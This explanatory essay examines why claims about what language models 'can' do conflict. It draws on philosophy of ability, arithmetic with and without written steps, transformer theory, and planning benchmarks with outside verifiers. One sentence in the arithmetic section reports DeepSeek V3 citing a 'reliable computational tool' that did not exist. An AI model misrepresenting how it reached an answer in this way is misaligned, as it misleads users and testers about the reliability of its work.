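# Disputes over what language models can do, and the test conditions behind them

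## What does it mean to say that a language model "can" do something?

Researchers have long disagreed about what large language models can do, including whether they can plan. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that people who credit the models with planning often mistake general knowledge about planning for a plan that someone could carry out. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) reported that better prompts dramatically improved the models' planning, with no outside program to check the results. On their own, the two titles seem to contradict each other.

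Similar pairs of claims exist for arithmetic, grammar, stories about what other people believe, and long puzzles. Some of them concern the same model in the same year. Often the two sides had run their tests differently. For example, one let the model write out its working and the other did not, or one accepted an answer that the other's grading program rejected. To see how much these differences matter, it helps to know how a model produces an answer and what "can" means.

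### How a language model answers a question

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The user or tester supplies the starting text, called the prompt. The model takes in this sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This loop produces all of the model's output one token at a time, from a one-word answer to a long computer program.

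The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe two stages of training: pre-training, which gives the model the general structure of language, and post-training, which steers it towards the behavior its developers want. The weights don't change during an ordinary test, so tests of the same model differ only in their conditions.

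A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. These steps help because the model takes its own earlier tokens as input, so it can use partial results it has already written, which it can't do if it must answer at once. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A tool is a separate program, such as a calculator or a search engine, that the model can call while it answers. The tool's result is added to the model's input. The output limit is the largest number of tokens that a model may produce in one response. If the chain of thought uses up the limit, the response ends before the answer, and an automatic grader will normally mark it wrong.

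The elicitation conditions ("conditions" for short) are everything the tester fixes when getting an answer from a model: the wording, the room to reason, the tools, any feedback, the number of tries, the length of the answer and the rule for scoring it. A tester has to settle all of these, knowingly or not.

### What "can" means

*The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (Lewis, 1976) describes a man named Tim who travels back to 1920 and lies in wait the next year to shoot his grandfather. Tim has a good rifle, long practice and a clear line of fire, so he can do it. But his grandfather died in bed in 1957, and nobody can change the past, so Tim can't do it. The philosopher Lewis accepted both conclusions. On his account, something can happen if it is compossible with certain facts, meaning that they could all hold together. Context determines which facts count, but often leaves the matter open.

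Lewis's everyday example is speaking Finnish. He can speak it and an ape can't, in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allow it and the ape's don't. Yet he warned readers not to take him to Helsinki as an interpreter, because he had never learned Finnish and so can't speak it. His speaking Finnish is compatible with the facts about his anatomy, but not with a larger set of facts that includes his lack of training. Lewis allowed a speaker to choose either set, but not to switch between them in one argument and then complain of a contradiction. He added that using "able", "ability", "capacity" or "power" instead would not help, since their meanings shift in the same way, and the same is true of "capability", the word that AI researchers prefer.

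A year later, the linguist Angelika Kratzer generalized the idea. *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer 1977) treats both words as relative to a body of facts, which a speaker can specify with a phrase such as "in view of his training". Something *must* be so if it follows from those facts, and *can* be so if it is compatible with them. When the speaker leaves the phrase out, listeners fill it in from the context. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, restates the analysis in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. A person can do something if, in at least one possible world, the person does it and the relevant facts are as they actually are. Those are the facts the speaker has *held fixed*.

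If F is the set of facts held fixed, adding facts to F may turn a "can" into a "cannot" but never the reverse, because added facts can only remove possibilities. To turn a "cannot" into a "can", a speaker must drop a fact from F or replace one, for instance by supposing that Lewis has taken lessons.

Schwarz shows how many readings a short sentence like "Charley can play the piano" allows. Charley is a skilled pianist on an Arctic expedition that has no piano. A concert agent at home, thinking of his training, says he can play. A fellow explorer who wants some music that evening says he can't. Neither is mistaken or lacks information the other has, and they would agree after one more sentence of explanation. Speakers could differ in the same way if Charley had a broken arm, or if he had never had a lesson but had the fingers for the piano and the question was which instruments he might take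 up.

### Luck, crocodiles and other objections

Mere compatibility is far too weak a requirement for language models. Schwarz describes Maisy, who stands in front of a safe without knowing its combination. Nothing about her or her surroundings prevents her from dialing 448-961-5237, which happens to be the right number. So in one sense she can open the safe, although most people would say that she can't, because she would need luck. Schwarz accepts both readings and holds that context decides whether accidental success counts. A language model is in Maisy's position with every question. Its weights give some probability, however tiny, to each possible next token, so as far as the weights are concerned, it "can" write any text if its tokens are chosen at random without restriction, including a flawless answer to a problem far beyond it.

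The usual remedy is to ask how often the model succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abilities (revised in 2025) describes a similar idea about people, Jaster's "success view", on which people have an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Someone still has to decide what proportion is high enough and which situations are relevant.

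Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects to Lewis's account on other grounds. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since someone could simply start speaking it without contradiction, so strict logical compatibility does not give the verdict Lewis wanted. Speaking Finnish is also compatible with irrelevant facts, such as who is President, and nobody can speak Finnish "relative to" those. Garrett thinks we could either keep the idea that "can" is relative to background facts and find a better account of the relation, or give up relativity altogether. Testers of language models in effect take the first option, but they put the conditions in place and count successes instead of trying to deduce what the weights and the prompt rule out.

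Garrett quotes a deeper complaint from the philosopher James Van Cleve. If no set of facts is better than any other, then a man menaced by a crocodile can escape relative to some facts and can't relative to others, and there is no answer to whether he can escape, all things considered. But the man's situation settles which facts are relevant, such as those about this crocodile, the river bank and his own legs. Similarly, for a company about to put a model into a product with a given prompt, tools and token budget, the question of whether the model can do a task has one answer. A headline about what "language models" can do has no such situation to settle the relevant facts.

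The speakers' interests determine which fact about Charley the sentence expresses, but his abilities need not depend on those interests. His fingers and memory are the same whoever is talking about him, and so are a model's weights. This addresses a related doubt in the Stanford entry, that a person's abilities surely do not depend on what other people happen to be interested in.

### The five parts of a complete claim

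Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition of "capability" in AI research. They observed that different groups had reached different conclusions about the same ability because they had tested on different samples, and they asked researchers to state what they mean by a capability to avoid merely apparent contradictions. One form they propose is "model *f* has capability *g* over domain *A*". If *g* is addition and *A* is the whole numbers, the claim is that the model's outputs approximate the correct sums over that domain. They also point out that a model is always tested together with some method of getting answers from it. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) makes the test method part of the definition, taking a capability to be what a system can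 do under a stated evaluation protocol.

Balasubramanian and colleagues give the most explicit formula. They take a model *M*, a distribution *Q* of questions, a distribution *P* of prompts and a metric *m* that scores each response. The capability is present if the average score over questions *q* and prompts *p* reaches a threshold τ:

E[*m*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ τ

They require the average to stay significantly above that baseline, even after small rewordings. The formula has no separate term for tools or token limits, but *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists both in an inventory drawn from a large number of published tests.

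A complete claim that a model can do something has five parts: the model, the range of problems, the conditions, the scoring rule and the success rate required. The claim should give the model's version as well as its name, since developers often adapt one model into several. The range of problems should be no wider than the test items can support. The scoring rule is strictly one of the conditions, but it is listed separately because people easily forget it. On scoring, Carro and colleagues warn against confusing a criterion, such as correctness, with the metric used as a proxy for it.

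Suppose a tester gives a model 200 dates between 1900 and 2099 and asks for the day of the week of each. The model may write up to 500 tokens of working, has no tools and gets one try. An answer counts if it is the right weekday, and the tester will say the model "can" do the task if it gets at least 90% right. The model gets 188 right, or 94%. To show what each part of this setup does, the tester then repeats the test, changing one part each time and keeping the rest as they were in the original.

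| Entry changed | Right answers out of 200 | Rate required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 188 (94%) | 90% | can |
| Conditions: the weekday at once, with no working | 58 (29%) | 90% | cannot |
| Range: dates in the twelfth century, under the older Julian calendar | 96 (48%) | 90% | cannot |
| Scoring rule: every step of the working must be right too | 164 (82%) | 90% | cannot |
| Success rate: 99% | 188 (94%) | 99% | cannot |

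The model is the same throughout, and the tester can reach the last two verdicts from the original 200 responses without running it again. A blind guess at a weekday is right one time in seven, or about 14%, so a psychologist who takes "can" to mean "does better than chance" would say that a model scoring 29% without working can do the task. If the rules allowed ten tries per item and required only one right answer, independent blind guesses would solve about 79% of the items, since 1 − (6/7)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79.

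### Restating a dispute

Suppose Ann, who ran the original test, says the model can work out weekdays, while Ben, who demanded the answer at once, says it cannot. We can examine their dispute, and the real ones that follow, by writing the conditions into both claims and asking whether each side would accept the other's completed claim. Neither has reason to deny that the model scored 94% with working and 29% without it. If both accept the completed claims, whatever they still disagree about is the real disagreement.

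Ann and Ben may still disagree. Ben might say that a model that needs its notes does not really know the calendar, in which case they disagree about which conditions make a fair test. Or they might disagree about who deserves the credit for a correct answer. Anwar and colleagues mention a model that can add and is given a prompt that fully explains how to multiply using addition. If it then multiplies correctly, it is unclear whether it already had the ability or gained it from the prompt. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) raises a similar concern about people who give a model hints on how to improve its plan. The relevance of this method is doubtful when the person does not know the answer either.

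Ben might also reject the completed claim and say he meant that the model would score below 90% on these dates under any conditions. Ann's 188 right answers refute that much stronger claim. One set of conditions under which a model succeeds is enough to show that it "can" do something, whereas a "cannot" without stated conditions covers every prompt and token allowance that anyone might try. Anwar and colleagues note that prompting and further training often reveal signs of new capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a capability is missing. Many published "cannot" claims accurately report one test but don't prove that the model would fail under other conditions.

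Other disputes are about facts. If Ben repeats Ann's test with all five entries the same and counts 120 right answers where she counted 188, rewording their claims will not reconcile them. One of them may have an error in the answer key, or the developer may have changed the model without changing its name. The hypothesis that differing conditions explain a dispute therefore has to be tested in each case, and it may turn out to be false.

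## Can language models do arithmetic if they may not write out the steps?

Arithmetic is the simplest case because a tester can change only whether the model may write out its working, while keeping the model and the problems the same. In early 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, got only 59% of three-digit multiplications right. Some researchers saw such results as a sign of a basic limit on reasoning, while others had already reported that models did much better when they wrote down their steps.

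### One multiplication by hand

Take 317 × 316. The school method multiplies 317 by each digit of 316, starting from the right, and adds up the rows.

| Row | One-digit products | Carries | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 317 × 6 | 42, 6, 18 | 4, 1 | 1,902 |
| 317 × 1 | 7, 1, 3 | none | 3,170 |
| 317 × 3 | 21, 3, 9 | 2 | 95,100 |

The sum is 100,172, and adding the columns takes three more carries, for a total of nine one-digit products and six carries. The method produces the first digit of the answer last, as the carry out of the ten-thousands column. That column overflows only because of a carry from the thousands column, which overflows only because of a carry from the hundreds. Replacing 317 with 316 gives 99,856, so changing the last digit of one factor changes the first digit of the answer from 1 to 9.

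A person doing arithmetic by hand writes the digits of the answer from right to left, but a language model writes them from left to right. If it can't write out the steps first, it must work out all the carries before it produces the first token of the answer.

A model can often guess part of a product. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calculated how much each part of the input reduces the uncertainty about each digit of the product. For two three-digit numbers, the leading digits remove about 79% of the uncertainty about the product's leading digit, and the final digits completely determine its final digit. But the final digits remove only about 10% of the uncertainty about the second-to-last digit. A model that has learned these regularities will often get the first and last digits of a product right and the middle ones wrong, as the models tested in the paper did.

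### What a transformer can compute before it answers

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. A layer can draw on all the earlier tokens at once, so a longer text involves more computation. But the number of layers is fixed, however hard the question is, and this limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before producing the next token. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this limit partly explains why models struggled with long calculations.

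Writing out the steps lets the model perform more operations in sequence, because each token it writes requires another pass through its layers. It also gives the model partial results to reuse. Nye and colleagues also expected written steps to keep small errors from growing over a long calculation, since a written digit is exact while a value inside the network can be slightly off.

Theorists ask which problems a transformer with perfectly chosen weights could solve for inputs of any length *n*. The standard results assume that the number of layers stays fixed as *n* grows, that the network's width grows at most polynomially, and that each number inside it has a precision on the order of log *n* bits. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) relates the number of steps a transformer writes out to the problems it can solve. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026)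 gives the result for polynomially many steps, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) gives the one for unlimited steps.

| Written steps | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| About log *n* | Only problems in L, which need very little memory; not far beyond TC⁰ |
| About *n* | Among others, every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve |
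| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The circuits in the first row may be very wide, with a number of gates that grows polynomially, and a gate may count how many of its inputs are on. They can do many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence, so they probably cannot follow five cups through a long series of shuffles. A model that writes out its steps can do this easily, because it can note the order of the cups after each shuffle and work only from the latest note. The proof that the circuits cannot do it depends on a conjecture, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ is a class of problems for circuits whose depth grows with log *n*. Most theorists believe the conjecture, but *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) states that the gain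 from written steps depends on it.

This theory does not explain why models multiply badly, though people often cite it for that. The same paper points out that multiplying whole numbers is in TC⁰. The school method looks sequential only because a person does one thing at a time. The nine products in the example do not depend on one another, so a network could compute them all at once, and there are known ways to work out a chain of carries in parallel. However, *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) describes a proof that, if the conjecture holds, no transformer of this kind can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length without written steps, although one with a fixed number of layers can do so with them.

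A theorem about inputs of every length also has little bearing on three-digit numbers. There are only 810,000 ordered pairs of them, few enough for a large network to store every answer. Besides, the theorems concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training will find them, as *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* acknowledges. Nothing in GPT-4's design made its errors on three-digit products unavoidable, so they must have come from what it had learned and how the testers asked.

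### Experiments from 2021 to 2023

GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was known to struggle to add numbers of more than three digits when given only a few examples. Starting from this weakness, Nye and colleagues took pre-trained models with between 2 million and 1 billion weights and fine-tuned them, or trained them further on one task, with 100,000 additions of numbers up to eight digits long. One group of models was trained only on questions and answers. The other was also trained on a "scratchpad" with each column sum and carry written out. Above a certain size, the models with scratchpads learned to add, while those without failed even at the largest size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, the models without scratchpads failed completely, and those with them improved steadily with size.

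The researchers then asked for the value of polynomials such as −7*x*² + 7*x* + 5 at a given *x*. A much larger model, with 137 billion weights and four examples in its prompt, got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% when it wrote out the value of each term first. A model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on the task, got 31.8% and 50.7%. Writing out the steps helped both models, but they still got about half or more of the problems wrong.

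Two results from the same paper, on predicting the output of short Python programs, suggest that writing out steps does not help a model that has not learned to write them correctly. With three examples in the prompt, the scratchpad raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%, but only after the researchers relaxed the scoring rule. Under the original rule it scored roughly zero, because the model kept using the wrong variable name for its final value. On programs written by people, with only about 1,100 training examples, direct answers were 10% accurate and scratchpad answers 5%.

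A month later, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described a method that required no additional training. The researchers put a few worked examples with the reasoning written out into the prompt, and the model imitated the format. With eight such examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, set a record on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, beating a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 with a separate program to help pick out correct answers. The method worked only in large enough models.

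*Faith and Fate* appeared the next year and reached a much gloomier conclusion. It is easy to remember it as a test of answers without working, but Dziri and colleagues varied that condition and several others. They used numbers of up to five digits, along with logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. For multiplication, the main conditions and results were these:

| Condition | Model | Result |
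|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-4, ChatGPT | 59% and 55% for three digits by three; near zero for the largest problems |
| Examples with answers only | GPT-4 and others | Hardly better |
| Examples with written steps | GPT-4 | Better at most sizes, but falling to zero for the largest |
| Fine-tuning on about 1.8 million answers | GPT-3 | Almost perfect on the sizes in training; a sharp fall beyond them |
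| Fine-tuning on written steps | GPT-3 | Almost perfect on the sizes in training; failure beyond them |
| Fine-tuning for much longer, with and without steps | GPT-3 | No improvement on larger sizes |

The experiment in the last row cost about $90,000 in computing. The researchers were looking for "grokking", in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. They also tested a common explanation for poor results, that models' tokens cut numbers into uneven pieces. They trained a smaller model, GPT-2 XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplications with one token per digit, and it still failed on three-digit problems.

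Dziri and colleagues checked the steps as well as the answers. Single steps were mostly right, but the share of fully correct steps fell towards zero further into the calculation, and more of the mistakes came from earlier errors than from new ones. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. Calculations that the model got right had appeared in its training data, in whole or in part, more often than those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations and had not learned a general method, and that transformers might be inherently limited on such tasks.

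This evidence is strong for the models tested but weaker for transformers in general, as the researchers partly recognized. They could not afford to fine-tune on every problem up to five digits by five digits, which they estimated would cost $12 million without steps and about $700 million with them. They also acknowledged that transformers can in principle express all their tasks. Their mathematical argument assumes a fixed chance of error at each step and little chance of recovery, so it applies only to the extent that a model makes errors in that way.

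### Multiplying without writing, after 2023

Ordinary training fails to teach transformers to multiply in one go, although their design does not rule it out. To find out why, *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined a small model that had succeeded. It had been trained with implicit chain of thought, which starts with written steps and gradually removes them until the model answers directly. The researchers found that the model had learned to link digits that lie far apart in the text, as the carries in 317 × 316 require. Ordinary training, which rewards a model for predicting the next token, does not encourage it to learn those links.

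According to a University of Chicago article, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, models with 2 to 12 layers all scored below 1% on four-digit by four-digit multiplication after standard fine-tuning. The researchers then made one change to the training of a two-layer model, adding a signal that encouraged it to keep track of intermediate values. Its accuracy rose to 99%, with no written steps to learn from. The network stored partial products in a tree-like pattern and retrieved them later. A very shallow transformer can therefore multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps if it is trained suitably.

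*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the layout instead. When the numbers are written on a single line, digits that must interact end up far apart. If the digit products are set out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only neighboring entries, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. However, that network repeats a small local operation many times, so it also works in steps, even though it doesn't write them as text. The result shows that multiplication is easy for a machine designed for it, but a language model has to work with the problem as people type it.

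Large commercial models have become much better at answering without visible working. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 report, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.5 a large set of tests to complete without a chain of thought.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (500 problems) | 100% | 100% |
| GSM1k, grade-school word problems (1,205) | 84% | 97% |
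| Competition mathematics (897) | 39% | 77% |

The report doesn't break down its arithmetic score by number of digits, so we cannot tell how long the numbers can get before accuracy falls. But we can no longer say without qualification that language models cannot do arithmetic in one go. Both models were tested under the same conditions, so the rise from 39% to 77% means that Astra is better at this.

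A model may have seen the problems behind such scores in training. Subramani suspected this and, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote new questions that link several facts. One requires the model to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 tries, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 30% of the time. Subramani then added more steps. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, and to 20% when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace. The questions are few and mostly not arithmetic, but they show that a stronger model reaches the same kind of limit after a few more steps.

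A model that writes out no steps may still work through several internally. Press reports before Astra's release described it as a looped transformer, which passes its results through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Raschka explains the design in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. Subramani thinks that looping may explain Astra's results, even though the model's depth is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Each round gives the network another chance to retrieve a fact and can pass on far more information than a single written token holds. A fixed number of rounds still limits the computation per token, but the limit is higher than for a single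 pass through the same layers.

### What each side can still claim

Stated with its test conditions, the negative claim is that GPT-4 in early 2023, given only the question, got 59% of three-digit products right, and that GPT-3, fine-tuned on small multiplications with or without steps, failed on larger ones. The positive claim is that PaLM, given eight worked examples with reasoning, solved more grade-school word problems than any earlier system. The two claims are compatible. The tests differ in more than whether the model writes out steps. A grade-school word problem usually needs a few operations on small numbers, while multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 one-digit products before any adding.

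Dziri and colleagues also held, more broadly, that written steps could not give models what they called full mastery, a success rate of 100% on sizes inside and outside the training data. They had tested models with written steps, as their opponents recommended, so test conditions alone do not explain the disagreement. Newer models have made at least the practical part of the claim out of date. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the developer sanand0 (2025), dozens of models multiplied seven pairs of numbers, the longest with nine digits each, and could write out their working. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 were right in all 35 tries, five for each pair.

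A year earlier, no model was credited with solving the nine-digit problem, partly because the tester's answer key was wrong. The key came from JavaScript, a programming language, which had rounded the 18-digit product, so an exactly correct answer did not match it. The problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is also so well known that a model might remember the product. The other six problems are better evidence. One of them multiplies two seven-digit numbers, well beyond the sizes at which GPT-4's accuracy had dropped to zero. Seven problems cannot show that a model would succeed at every length, and small errors may still add up over a very long answer.

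### Do written steps reveal an ability or supply part of it?

The word "elicits" in the title of Wei and colleagues' paper implies that the model already had the ability and the prompt brought it out. There is a good argument for this, since the eight examples in the prompt change none of the model's weights and are far too few to teach arithmetic. The model must already have been able to do each step, and the examples led it to write the steps down.

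On the other view, the written steps are part of the computation. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scratchpad as a working memory in which the model stores intermediate results and reuses them. Without it, a model with the same weights may be unable to finish the problem. The theory supports this view for long problems outside TC⁰. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of this kind can answer every case of such a problem without writing out steps, so no prompt could bring out that ability.

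Extra text can help a language model do mathematics even when the text stores no partial results. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%, although the interface reported no hidden reasoning. The extra tokens probably gave the network more places to compute in parallel. So some of the benefit of a longer text comes from the added room for computation, and Astra could do more of this mathematics without steps than its first score suggested.

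Doing arithmetic without written steps takes two abilities. The first is knowing which step comes next and doing it correctly. Written steps show this ability only if the model chooses them itself. In the prompts with worked steps that Dziri and colleagues used, the testers spelled out the whole procedure, so some of the credit belongs to them. But in the test by sanand0, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote 8,901,234 as 9,000,000 − 98,766 to make a multiplication easier, without being told to. The second ability is holding all the intermediate results and combining them before the first digit appears. Written steps don't show whether a model can do this, because they make it unnecessary, as paper does for a person who can't multiply three-digit numbers in their head.

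A calculator or a short program makes the first ability largely unnecessary too. The model then has to recognize that the problem is a multiplication, copy both numbers correctly and report the result. A company that needs correct invoices may care only about getting the right answer, but a correct answer would be poor evidence that the model itself can multiply. The tester would also have to check that the model had called the tool, because DeepSeek V3, in the same informal test, referred to a "reliable computational tool" that did not exist.

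## Can language models plan, or only with something checking their plans?

The most important condition in the dispute about planning is whether anything checks the model's answers while it is still working. Researchers at Arizona State University reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve only about a third of simple block-stacking problems by itself. They reported in the same paper that GPT-4 solved most of a sample of its failed problems once a program had pointed out its mistakes.

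### A planning problem with three blocks

Blocksworld, a standard test in research on automated planning, has colored blocks on a table and one hand that can hold a single block. Suppose the red block is on the blue one, and the yellow block is beside them. The goal is to have blue on yellow and yellow on red. The hand can pick up a block from the table, unstack it from another block, put it down on the table or stack it on another block. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

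| Step | Action | Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack red from blue | Red is on blue and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds red; blue is clear |
| 2 | Put down red | The hand holds red | All three blocks are on the table |
| 3 | Pick up yellow | Yellow is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds yellow |
| 4 | Stack yellow on red | The hand holds yellow; red is clear | Yellow is on red |
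| 5 | Pick up blue | Blue is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds blue |
| 6 | Stack blue on yellow | The hand holds blue; yellow is clear | Blue is on yellow, which is on red |

The order of the moves matters. Putting blue on yellow first achieves half the goal, but then yellow can't be picked up because blue is on top of it. Stacking yellow on red first buries the blue block under both. Because the two halves of the goal interfere with each other, a list of sensible-looking steps may not work.

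Researchers write such problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A state *s* is the set of facts that are true at one moment. An action *a* has a set of preconditions, pre(*a*), a set of facts it makes true, add(*a*), and a set it makes false, del(*a*). The action is possible if *s* contains all of pre(*a*), and it leads to the new state

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and every goal fact is true at the end. The program VAL checks this by simulating the plan one action at a time. If the plan in the table stacked blue on yellow at step 4 and then tried to pick up yellow, VAL would report an unmet precondition because yellow is not clear. VAL is a sound verifier, meaning a program that never accepts a wrong answer. It needs the rules, the starting position and the goal, but not a known solution to compare the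 plan against. It checks only the rules written in the PDDL file, so it will accept a plan that breaks a rule missing from that file.

### The case that models only guess

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Subbarao Kambhampati of the Arizona State group argues that language models perform "approximate retrieval", reconstructing likely text from patterns in their training data, and therefore produce plausible guesses. Planning requires knowing actions and their effects, and assembling that knowledge into a sequence that will work. Kambhampati accepts that models have much of the knowledge but denies that they assemble it. A model's wedding plan can look convincing because nobody intends to carry it out exactly as written.

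Subbarao Kambhampati counts a shortcut that gives the right answer as reasoning only if the system can also establish that the answer is correct. He accepts that fine-tuning on solved problems might improve a model's guesses, but says it would merely turn planning into retrieval. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, of which he is the first author, says that models can neither plan nor verify plans in autonomous mode, where a model must produce the whole answer without help from an outside checker, tool or person.

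The paper also argues that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning, because some problems need far more computation than others. This is a good objection when the model answers immediately, but a model that writes a longer chain of thought does more computation, as the work on arithmetic showed. The paper replies in a footnote that asking for a chain of thought changes the original prompt. In effect, the argument assumes that the model writes no intermediate steps.

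### GPT-4's plans without help

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests such claims with about 26,250 prompts covering eight kinds of task. Six kinds ask the model to write a plan, such as the most efficient plan or a new plan after an unexpected change. The other two ask it to judge a given plan or predict the result of a series of actions. Software generates the problems and marks the answers, so nobody has to decide whether a plan looks reasonable. In obfuscated versions, arbitrary words or strings replace the meaningful names, but the logic stays the same.

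GPT-4 wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of 600 Blocksworld problems. Its lowest score on the Blocksworld tasks was 28%, for applying the pattern of one plan to a new problem, and its highest was 87%, for the easiest test of recognizing a familiar goal in a different form. This spread is a reason not to treat planning as one skill. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) adds a statistical analysis of models' answers to eight planning tasks from another benchmark, which found evidence of distinct underlying abilities.

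*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) tested different models and prompts on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks and on Logistics problems, in which trucks and airplanes deliver packages. The last row of the table comes from a similar test in the 2024 position paper.

| Model and prompt | Blocksworld | Logistics | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
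|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, one solved example | 1% | – | 0% |
| GPT-3.5, one solved example | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4, one solved example | 34% | 14% | 4% |
| GPT-4, no example | 35% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, one example with every state written out | 36% | – | 9% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on solved problems | 20% | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus, no example | 59% | – | 0% |

These figures are old, and later models did much better. The paper's often-quoted average of about 12% for GPT-4 must include the obfuscated problems, since GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had a limited effect, yet fine-tuning on 1,000 solved problems raised GPT-3's score from 1% to 20%. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Bohnet, Nova and colleagues, 2024) also reported gains from fine-tuning on the best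 possible plans, and examined the effect of putting many solved examples into the prompt. Autonomous mode rules out outside help during the test, but testers still have many choices, such as whether to fine-tune the model and how many solved examples to put in the prompt.

One impossible action makes a whole plan invalid, so Valmeekam and colleagues also marked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under more forgiving rules. When they ignored the conditions each action requires and any facts it makes false, about 39% of the plans still failed to reach the goal. The rest reached it, so many of GPT-4's failed plans contained useful actions that interfered with one another. For comparison, 39 of 50 people (78%) produced a valid plan when given one Blocksworld problem each.

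### Putting a checker in the loop

The group's proposed remedy is LLM-Modulo, a system that combines a language model with outside checkers. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Software, or the model itself, translates the plan into the form that the checkers need.
3. "Hard" critics such as VAL test whether the plan is correct. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style.
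4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt and the model tries again. Returning a rejected answer in this way is called back-prompting.

People help write the rules and clarify the problem, but they take no part in the loop. If the hard critics are sound, every plan the system returns is correct according to the rules. But the system may never return one, because the model has to come up with a valid plan first.

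Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans and a validator, VAL, check them, with up to 15 rounds of feedback. For each domain, they chose 50 problems that GPT-4 had already failed.

| Domain | Failed problems then solved | Average rounds when solved | Estimated success on all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 41 of 50 (82%) | 3.7 | 88% |
| Logistics | 35 of 50 (70%) | 3.3 | 74% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 | 14% |

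The last column adds the problems that GPT-4 solved on its first attempt, assuming that the 50 failures were typical. For Blocksworld, this gives 34.3% + 0.82 × 65.7% ≈ 88%. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* reports that performance "improves to 82%" without mentioning that GPT-4 had already failed all of these problems, so it understates how well the whole procedure would probably do.

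The published exchanges show that GPT-4 did not always use the feedback. In one Blocksworld problem, GPT-4 produced three plans in a row that included picking up a yellow block with another block on top of it, even though VAL had identified this error after each attempt. In an obfuscated problem, GPT-4 responded that the goal was impossible and repeated this until the rounds ran out.

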